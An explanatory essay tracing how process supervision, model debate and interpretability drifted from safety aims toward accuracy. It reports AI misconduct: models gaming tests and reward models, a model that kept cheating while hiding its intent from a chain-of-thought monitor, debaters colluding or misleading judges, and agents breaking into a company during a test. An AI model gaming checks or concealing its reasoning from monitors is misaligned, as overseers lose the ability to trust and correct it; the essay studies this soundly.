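A single doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.99 at every step scores about 0.90, but only about 0.27 if one of those probabilities drops to 0.30.

To test the reward model, the team had GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem, then checked the final answer of the solution the reward model scored highest. In this best-of-N test, that answer was right for 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems. Process supervision beat outcome supervision regardless of the number of solutions, and the gap widened as the number grew. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the process reward model's choices were right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome reward model's choices and 61.3 percent for the most common answer.

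The two large reward models had trained on different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the type of feedback. Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labelers and supervised smaller models. These models trained on identical solutions and differed only in the type of feedback, and process supervision again performed better. They attributed this to more precise feedback. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a model learns little from being told that an attempt failed and more from being told where.

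This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiments, where both kinds of supervision led to similar final-answer scores. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference to the amount of feedback. In their own results, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better than outcome supervision when they used more of it.

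Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. They hoped this result would lead to wider adoption of process supervision, with good side effects for alignment, but said they did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualified the claim with "at least in the math domain".

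The experiments tested only the performance half of this claim. For the safety half, Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while outcomes are a proxy that a model may learn to exploit. They trained a reward model to check solutions and used it to pick from finished ones, but deliberately did not use its scores to train the model that wrote them. The experiments therefore could not show whether a model rewarded for its steps would reason more honestly or find ways to fool the reward model. OpenAI's announcement made this unclear by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning".

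The measure of success also changed. Uesato and colleagues had measured how often correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues ranked their reward models by how often the chosen solution had the right final answer, and counted it as a strength that process supervision won "even when judged based solely on outcomes". That argument was a good way to persuade people who care about accuracy, but it also gave them a reason to adopt the method for accuracy alone. In December 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* listed process supervision among techniques that improve an already trained model's abilities, with a gain of about 8 percent over outcome supervision.

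### Counting right answers instead of judging steps

Human labels were the expensive part, and adopters replaced them within months. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, described human annotation as a cost that held back the development and use of process reward models. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which a computer can estimate without any human judgement:

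1. Take a solution as far as the step in question.
2. Have a language model finish it N times.
3. Compare each final answer with the known correct one.
4. Record the share of completions that succeed (a "soft" label), or record 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does (a "hard" label).

Suppose a problem asks for the total area of nine square tiles with sides of 2 metres. A solution contains the step "the area of one tile is 2 + 2 = 4 square metres". The number is right, but the reasoning is wrong because area requires multiplication. The computer finishes the solution eight times. Six completions multiply 4 by 9 to get the correct answer, 36, and the other two contain a mistake. The soft label for the step is therefore 6/8, or 0.75, and the hard label is 1, although a human checker would have marked the step as wrong.

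The opposite error can happen too. A correct but unusual step in a difficult proof may score 0 because the model that finishes the solutions is too weak to build on it.

The label thus describes what is likely to happen after a step and does not directly measure whether the step is sound. Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model had almost the same target. It also made a prediction after every step, and each step's label was whether that solution eventually reached the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* used eight endings instead of one, which makes the estimate less noisy. It is still an estimate of the outcome, but researchers now called it process supervision.

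This may do little harm in mathematics, since nothing a model writes can alter the stored answer. But the argument about manipulated users fails, because it depended on keeping later results out of the reward for an earlier action. If an assistant's final result is a user's rating, a flattering remark makes a good rating more likely, so counting completions would give that remark a high score. This problem matters more as the technique spreads to agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an individual action is not clear-cut in such settings, so researchers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes.

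Wang and colleagues stated no safety aim and measured success by accuracy. Training with their step rewards raised the score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33 percent on MATH. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model raised the scores to 81.8 and 31.3 percent. Choosing among 256 solutions with the process reward model then raised accuracy further. Wang and colleagues also found that their automatic labels beat PRM800K on MATH, though their dataset was four times as large and PRM800K's labels described solutions from a different model.

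They also compared the labels for 160 steps with their own judgements. With four completions per step, the hard labels were right 86 percent of the time. More completions made the labels less accurate, probably because a bad step then had more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

One of their results bears on scalable oversight, although they did not present it that way. When a small reward model chose among a large model's solutions, it did worse than taking the most common answer. They recommended using a more powerful reward model. That is good advice for raising a score, but nobody can follow it when supervising a system more capable than any available judge.

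Others soon refined the method. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes two related methods, MiPS and OmegaPRM. OmegaPRM saves computation by using binary search to find the first mistake, halving the section left to check each time. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trained a reward model on about 200,000 solutions, using each step's success rate itself, such as 0.75, as the target.

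### What the automatic labels missed

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba reported building process reward models for Qwen, the company's family of language models. They first labelled reasoning steps by counting completions, but the results were disappointing. They then compared these labels with labels from people and from a language model asked to judge each step.

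They used two tests. In the best-of-8 test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct. In ProcessBench, the model must identify the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them, so a model that never reports an error scores zero.

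| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Completions, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The Qwen team's own completion labels scored highest on final answers and human labels came third, though all four sets were within two points of one another and below the 66.2 percent reached by taking the most common answer. Human labels were far better for finding mistakes, despite being the smallest set. A researcher who looked only at the best-of-8 column would have dropped the human labels and considered that an improvement.

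Zhang and colleagues traced the reversal to solutions with right answers and wrong steps, which were more common on harder problems. On the best-of-8 test, a step checker loses a point for correctly marking down such a solution and gains one for approving it. Among these solutions, the original *Math-Shepherd* reward model found the mistake in 13.9 percent, and a model trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2 percent. Several public process reward models also gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 percent of solutions. The lowest score largely determines how a solution ranks, so these models were mostly scoring answers, which Zhang and colleagues called a "process-to-outcome shift".

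To fix this, they kept a training example only when the completions and the language-model judge agreed on where the mistake was, which left about 40 percent of the data. The resulting reward model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and found 53.9 percent of the mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. A commercial team working mainly on mathematical performance had restored the step checking that earlier adopters lost, because it went back to measuring whether the model could check steps. But it did not restore human endorsement, since no person judged the steps in the new training data.

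The same results weaken the claim of a negative alignment tax. Alibaba's largest process reward model reached 69.3 percent on the best-of-8 test, while an outcome reward model of the same size reached 68.9. The comparison is not conclusive because the models had different training data, but few developers would pay for step labels to gain 0.4 points.

### Back to final answers

DeepSeek gave up step rewards for its reasoning model and relied on checkable final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labeling could not scale with training. Using a learned step checker also made reward hacking more likely, and retraining it would have complicated the work. DeepSeek still considered such checkers useful for choosing among finished answers,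 but not worth the overhead in large-scale reinforcement learning.

These are reasonable engineering reasons, and the point about reward hacking is also a fair safety criticism of process supervision, because a model can fool a learned judge of steps just as it can fool a learned judge of answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* makes the same objection and proposes replacing the learned judge with programs that check each step against fixed rules.

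DeepSeek's success also changed how theorists saw process supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) cites it, along with the success of labels derived from outcomes, as evidence that the statistical benefits of process supervision may be less fundamental than people had thought. In *Save the Good Prefix* (January 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote that most reinforcement learning for reasoning relied on outcome rewards. They still wanted step feedback, because a single reward at the end gives no credit for the correct part of a failed solution. They objected to outcome rewards because they waste information, whereas Stuhlmüller and Byun had objected because they reward cheating.

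Some adopters still check the reasoning process, which was the basis of the safety argument, but they do so for their own reasons. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), which concerns questions about company finances, cites Lightman and colleagues to justify a program that checks the arithmetic and the source of each citation without access to the right answer. This does check the process, but only the parts a program can verify, which leaves out most of the decisions Ought wanted humans to supervise.

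### Rewarding reasoning or reading it

Safety researchers kept working on the original question. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) studies how systems can keep improving once they surpass the people who supervise them. The researchers train a process reward model on human labels for the easier MATH problems, then use it to score solutions to the hardest ones. The method is close to Lightman and colleagues', but it uses no human labels for the hardest problems, which stand in for tasks that a future supervisor could not label. Because the correct answers to these problems are known, the researchers can check whether the reward model still scores solutions accurately.

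A second line of research returned to the argument about later consequences. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Steven Byrnes (2023) examined a version of process-based supervision that he attributed to Holden Karnofsky. In this version, a system may think for hours without anyone seeing how, as long as it is cut off from the outside world. It then proposes one next step and is rewarded according to people's judgment of the proposal, not what happens afterwards.

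Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 under the name MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at time t on the sum of the rewards that follow:

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA trains a model only on rₜ + aₜ, where aₜ is an overseer's approval of the action, based partly on where the overseer expects it to lead. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, because these increased its reward at the second stage. Under MONA, the second-stage reward was not used to train the first stage, and the model did not learn to write easy tests. *Math-Shepherd* does the reverse and uses the final result to label every earlier step.

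Byrnes agreed that the approach deals with this problem, but thought harder ones remained. A system trained on its auditors' approval may learn to manipulate them. It may also acquire longer-term goals that happen to fit its training and later diverge from what people intended. He expected the alignment tax to be zero or negative for current systems but very high for much more capable ones. He compared a system trained on approval to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that only the boss's opinion of that email matters. Such an employee would be poor at long projects, which depend on learning from what happened last time. If Byrnes is right, Lightman and colleagues' result provides little evidence about the systems for which the safety argument matters most.

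The behaviour that worried Stuhlmüller and Byun has since occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the test was scored.

Bowen Baker, a co-author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and colleagues at OpenAI studied a milder form of this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their model was learning to write code that passed tests, and it sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it would cheat. A weaker model acting as a monitor caught far more of the cheating when it read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalized the model during training whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. Under strong pressure,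 the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it would, and the monitor lost most of its value.

This result fits Uesato and colleagues' warning that written steps need not represent what a network is doing. The model was still rewarded for passing the tests, even by cheating, so the result does not refute pure process supervision. But most practical training includes some rewards for outcomes, and in such training, rewarding or penalizing visible reasoning can teach a model to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does.

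Later in 2025, researchers from several AI companies, universities and institutes, including Baker, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on how far people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. They called monitorability a fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to measure it and consider how training decisions affect it. They feared that training directly on the chain of thought, among other things, would damage it. In 2023 the safety argument had been that developers should reward models for reasoning that people endorse, but by 2025 many in the same community were advising developers to be very careful about rewarding the reasoning at all, so that people could still rely on it to detect misbehaviour.

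## Debate between models: from helping a weaker judge to improving answers

Uesato and colleagues expected that people would need methods such as debate to help them judge a model's reasoning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had designed debate, in *AI safety via debate* (2018), for problems where the flaw in an answer is too subtle for a person to notice, even with an explanation. A second system could point out the flaw. The person may be unable to judge that criticism either, so the first system replies, and the two continue until they reach a point the person can judge. The original safety question was whether a judge who could not solve a problem could reach the truth by watching two stronger systems argue about it.

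### Two opponents and a judge

The 2018 game has four steps.

1. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, which makes the game zero-sum.

The debates serve as training. Afterwards a system can answer directly, with no debate at all.

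The safety argument rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that lies will lose to an opponent that exposes it, and training should push both agents towards honesty. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting. They also considered rewarding both agents for being honest, but nobody can define honesty for the agents in advance, so the two could collude on lies that sound consistent, which making them compete is meant to prevent.

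Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each agent attacks the weakest point it can find, so the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the judge never hears most of them.

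Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve, to estimate how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. They modeled the human judge as a fast program that reads a question and returns true or false.

- H alone, written H(q), can settle only problems that are easy to compute.
- If an agent proposes a solution x and H checks it, the judge can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check: there is an x such that H(q, x) is true.
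- If a second agent can object with y, the judge can settle harder problems still: there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true.

Each further reply adds a layer. If the number of replies can grow with the length of the question and the debaters play perfectly, the same simple judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time.

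For example, two agents might debate how many primes there are below a billion. One states the total and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The first agent then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about 30 rounds, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

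Irving and colleagues called these results analogies. A human judge isn't a program, and people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. A judge might also not understand the concepts a good argument depends on.

Their one machine experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time from six pixels and 48.2 percent from four. In the debate, two agents took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest agent won 88.9 percent of the games with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four.

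The comparison is a little uneven, because the judge in these debates chose between two digits instead of ten, but the liar got credit for an image if any of the nine possible lies worked. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and any mistake by the judge counted as a win for it, the honest agent won only 74.4 and 59.7 percent of games. The agents could see the whole image, which stood in for being more capable than the judge, but they had no advantage in reasoning.

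### Copies that read each other's answers

Five years later, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a different procedure, now usually called multi-agent debate. Several copies of a language model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and revises its own, and this repeats until the copies agree or reach the limit on rounds.

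In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model calculated a total of 225 gems and the other 595. After reading the other copy's correct solution, the first copy fixed its number of rubies but made a new mistake and answered 560. It accepted 595 in the next round.

Du and colleagues mostly had three copies of the model behind ChatGPT debate for two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for biographies, the percentage of known facts stated correctly.

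| Task | One copy | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 63.9 | Not tested | 71.1 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | Not tested | 73.8 |

The improvement in arithmetic is large, but in grade-school mathematics the lead over a simple vote is within the margins of error, which are wide because the test had only 100 problems. Du and colleagues found cases where every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, and others where the group settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

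A second version looks more like the 2018 game. Liang, He and colleagues wanted to stop a model from sticking to its first answer when it reviews its own work (*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, 2023). They instructed one debater to disagree with another and had a third model act as judge. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of trick questions from 26 to 37 percent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to only 29.5 percent.

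| | Irving and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Opponents | Collaborators | Opponents, by instruction |
| Incentive | Training reward for winning | None | None |
| Who decides | A less capable judge | The copies, by agreeing | Usually the same model as the debaters |
| When it happens | During training | While answering | While answering |
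| Measure of success | Whether the judge reaches the truth | Accuracy | Accuracy and translation quality |

Liang and colleagues did try a weaker judge on a translation task, which professional translators scored from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 debaters scored 3.69 with GPT-3.5 as judge and 3.47 with Vicuna-13b, a weaker model. GPT-3.5 working alone averaged about 3.42 on the same test, so most of the gain from debate disappeared with the weaker judge. This result bears directly on the 2018 question, but Liang and colleagues used it to show that strong debaters matter more than a strong judge.

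### A shared name

Neither method began as an application of the safety proposal. Du and colleagues credited Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* as their inspiration. They called the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues the most similar work to theirs, but cited it only to point out that humans assess the debates there. Liang and colleagues did not cite the 2018 paper, and described the work of Du and colleagues as concurrent with their own. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of debate methods, does not cite the 2018 paper either.

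Multi-agent debate fails the first three of the four checks, because its users want better answers, they measure accuracy, and a weaker judge is absent or incidental. But it never had a safety motivation, so it is closer to a parallel invention with the same name than to a safety technique that lost its purpose.

Later authors merged the two histories. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, write that multi-agent debate was proposed both to improve reasoning and to supervise superhuman models. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), which uses debating models to recommend products, cites both the 2018 proposal and Du and colleagues as work on reasoning and factuality. A reader who starts from such papers could easily conclude that the purpose of debate was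 always to improve accuracy.

### Debate or a simple vote

Even for accuracy, the benefit of debate is doubtful. Smit and colleagues tested several methods with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions, three of them medical, and no method did best on all seven. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best version of Du and colleagues' debate method got 64 percent right, and Liang and colleagues' got 58 percent. Medprompt, which combines several separate answers without debate, got 65 percent and cost less.

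Liang and colleagues' method even did worse than its first debater's opening answer. Smit and colleagues blamed the second debater's instructions, which made it disagree even when the first was right. The 2018 rules avoid this by letting both agents defend the same answer. When Smit and colleagues told the debaters to agree 90 percent of the time, the method went from worst to best on the exam questions, but more disagreement worked better on the trick questions.

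This adjustment is reasonable if the goal is to answer exam questions, but a debater told to agree nine times in ten is of little use to a judge who relies on it to expose the first debater's mistakes.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of using several agents from the effect of letting them debate. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1 percent, the best of nine debate set-ups averaged 73.8 percent, and a vote on the copies' first answers, before any debate, averaged 76.9 percent. With Llama 3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent.

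The averages somewhat exaggerate the advantage of voting. Much of the difference for Qwen comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99 percent and that debate set-up scored 76 percent. Du and colleagues had found the opposite with another model. On Qwen's other six benchmarks, both methods scored about 73 percent. But voting takes much less computation, so it is the better choice even when the scores are equal.

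Choi and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. They treated an agent's belief as a tally of S imaginary votes, of which a share p are for the correct answer. The agent then reads n answers from others who hold the same belief on average, and adds them to its tally. About pn of those answers will be correct, so its new share is on average

(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p

Debate can move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but the agent's expected belief stays the same, a property that makes the process a martingale. Voting does better because it cancels out independent errors. If five agents each have a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly between two answers, the majority will be right about 68 percent of the time.

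The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. But the theory assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so it cannot show that good reasons never help. It also does not cover the 2018 game, where the judge must weigh the reasons. A vote helps only when the correct answer is already the most likely one. A judge who suspects that all the copies share a mistake or an intention to mislead learns nothing from their agreement.

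Adopters have mostly moved further towards agreement. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) responds to Choi and colleagues by showing every agent the result of the previous round's vote. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) finds that collaborative versions of debate are more accurate than adversarial ones. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, reports that most settle the debate by voting, out of convention rather than because anyone systematically compared the alternatives.

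### Experiments that kept the weaker judge

Debate does well on the fourth check, because a separate group of researchers has continued to test it as a form of scalable oversight. They often compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) assigned two models opposite answers and had them argue before a judge who knew less. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) used weaker language models as judges and extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. In both studies, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

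Consultancy is a weak baseline, however. A consultant who always persuaded the judge would leave the judge right only half the time, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that other researchers have criticized consultancy as a benchmark for this kind of work. A judge could do better with debate than with consultancy and still do no better than when working alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured how debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries changed judges' accuracy. Human judges improved, but results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be chance. These results are encouraging for the original plan, which had human judges, but are a reason for caution about experiments like Kenton and colleagues',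 which use models as judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) returns to the use Irving and colleagues intended for debate and examines whether it helps a weaker judge give a stronger model more accurate rewards. It also summarizes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. At a fixed gap in ability between the overseer and the system, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

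Some oversight researchers now doubt that the debaters should be opponents. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreements step by step and the judge reads the result. With one pair of models, this method beat debate by 6.3 percent on average for the weakest judges, but did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse for stronger ones. Chen and colleagues also favour cooperation, because they found that competing agents write misleading messages to win.

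Both findings are evidence against the claim that lies are easy to refute, at least with current models and judges. But Irving and colleagues chose a contest because they feared that agents with a shared reward would collude against the judge. Models that are only instructed to cooperate gain nothing by colluding, so these tests don't show what would happen if training rewarded both models for winning the judge's approval.

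## Interpretability: from detecting hidden dangers to explaining, editing and designing models

Interpretability studies the calculations inside a network, while preference learning, process supervision and debate rely on what a system writes or does. Interpretability appeals to safety researchers because its evidence does not have to depend on the system's own account of itself. For example, two debaters might collude against their judge, but researchers might still be able to tell from the debaters' internal calculations that they were lying.

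Many people who study the inside of models never had this purpose, because interpretability has more than one origin.

### Two reasons to look inside

Explainable AI grew out of concern about automated decisions about people, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. Users and regulators wanted grounds for trusting or challenging these decisions. In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme to help people understand AI systems and trust them to the right degree.

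Zachary Lipton had already objected, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what this meant. He separated transparency, which is knowing how a model works, from explanations produced afterwards, which can be convincing but wrong. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed several ways to evaluate explanations, including testing whether they help people with real tasks. They listed safety among the reasons for wanting explanations, because nobody can test a complex system in every situation, but they were concerned with untested cases rather than models that hide something.

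For images, the usual explanation was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected a classification. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and found that some saliency methods still produced much the same map.

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to understand how entire neural networks worked. According to a 2019 summary of his views by Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, Olah hoped that people could audit a powerful model before using it and catch problems that its behaviour did not show. The original safety question was therefore whether a model's internals would reveal deception or unintended goals. Olah also hoped that better understanding would let researchers design models more deliberately, and that people could learn from a model's knowledge without letting the model act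 in the world. These last two ideas later led to commercial products.

### How "mechanistic" became a label

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how Olah's approach met an older one from natural language processing (NLP), where researchers had been studying how neural networks represent grammar since at least 2016. These researchers held their first large workshop on the subject in 2018 and got their own track at the main NLP conference in 2020. That same year, Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his study of image networks from saliency maps.

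His approach was new in computer vision. When he and others moved on to language models in 2021, they entered a field that already used similar methods, but they mostly didn't know its literature. Many newcomers arrived through programmes for safety researchers, drawn by the argument that understanding language models could reduce an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they published mainly on blogs and forums. Some argued against publishing because the findings might help others build dangerous systems. NLP researchers complained that the newcomers kept reinventing tools that NLP already had.

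Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings of "mechanistic". A linguist's purely correlational study of where a network represents verb tense would count as mechanistic under some of them but not others.

| Meaning | What it covers | Does the linguist's study count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a network's internals | Yes |
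| Narrow cultural | Work from the community that grew up around AI safety | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | Yes |

The broad cultural meaning is spreading, partly because students need advisers and charities concerned with existential risk have given millions of dollars in grants. It is now hard to tell from the label why someone does the work, so the first of the four checks, the stated aim, is even less reliable here than elsewhere. Accounts of the history have also become less clear. The 2025 survey *Unboxing the Black Box* describes the two communities as "united by the same goal: AI safety". Saphra and Wiegreffe instead write that the older community wanted to understand how networks handle language.

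### Four techniques

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. Here, h denotes the list at one layer.

**Probing** asks whether h contains some piece of information. A researcher collects activations from, say, true and false statements, and fits a simple formula that tells them apart:

P(statement is false) = σ(w · h + b)

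Here σ is the same logistic function that reward models use, and fitting the formula sets the weights w and the constant b. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall early probes that seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

**Tracing a computation** tests whether a model uses the information found inside it. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in" and again on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then copies the activations at one place in the second run into the same place in the first. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that place helps carry the information. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task.

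The best-known example involves attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Given "ABABA", a model can predict "B" with an induction head, which finds an earlier "A" and attends to the token that followed it. The induction head relies on another head that has marked each position with the token before it.

**Sparse features** deal with the fact that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple picture of how this could happen. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such combinations by rewriting the activations as a sum:

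h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction that may correspond to a concept, and each f, which is never negative, measures how strongly that concept is active. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ). The penalty pushes most f values to zero, so only a few features explain any given word.

**Steering** changes the activations while the model runs:

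h′ = h + αv

A researcher can find the direction v by averaging the activations over texts that have some property and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. A positive α strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it.

### Induction heads as an entrance exam

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads in 2022 and said their research was ultimately motivated by safety. Within a year, other researchers used the finding to design faster models.

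Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a running summary, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere gave small models two artificial tests in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). In one, based on induction heads, a special symbol appears in a string of random symbols and again at the end, and the model must produce whatever followed it the first time. In the other, the model reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must answer "2" when it sees "a" again.

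An existing state space model, S4D, scored 35.6 percent on the induction test, while attention scored 100 percent. The team concluded that such models were poor at recalling earlier tokens and comparing them with later ones. Their new layer, H3, has one part that can detect a token and another that can store what came next, and it multiplies their outputs. H3 also scored 100 percent on the test. On ordinary web text, it came within 0.4 points of a standard model on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A hybrid that kept two attention layers did better than the standard model.

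*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach with harder recall and reasoning tests. The resulting design matched a standard model's quality with 20 percent less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Its layers ran about 100 times as fast as optimized attention on texts of 64,000 tokens.

These teams turned a description of something models can do into a test for new designs. It was an intelligent use of the finding, and a rare case of interpretability directly improving an architecture. It also shows the change of purpose. Olsson and colleagues looked inside a model to learn how it worked, whereas a designer needs only the test score. Researchers can tell that H3 passed without looking inside it, and they would have to work out the mechanism again in a layer without attention heads.

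### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues asked where a language model stores a fact and whether they could change it. They gave the model a prompt about the Space Needle's location and added random noise to the words "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring certain middle layers at the last word of the name was especially effective.

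Their editing method, ROME, treats part of such a layer as a memory. A table of numbers W turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value Wk, which represents what the model recalls about it. To make the model recall v instead, ROME changes the table to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ

It chooses u so that uᵀk = 1 and uᵀj is as close to zero as possible for the keys j of other subjects. Multiplying out gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v for the edited subject, and W′j ≈ Wj for the rest. In their best-known example, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and changes related answers to match. The team measured whether an edit succeeded, carried over to rephrased questions, and left other facts unchanged.

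ROME was of practical as well as scientific interest, since a company would like to correct an outdated fact without retraining its model. But in 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit. An edit can succeed at a layer where tracing finds little sign of the fact. This doesn't matter to people who only want to edit facts, but it should matter to anyone hoping to find and remove a dangerous goal, because a successful edit does not prove that the researcher understood the mechanism.

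ROME is not an example of a safety method that lost its purpose. It uses activation patching, which came from academic researchers in 2020, and its main aim was not to detect deception. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Neel Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, counted activation patching as mechanistic in an influential 2022 guide, but not ROME.

### Reading biology out of a model

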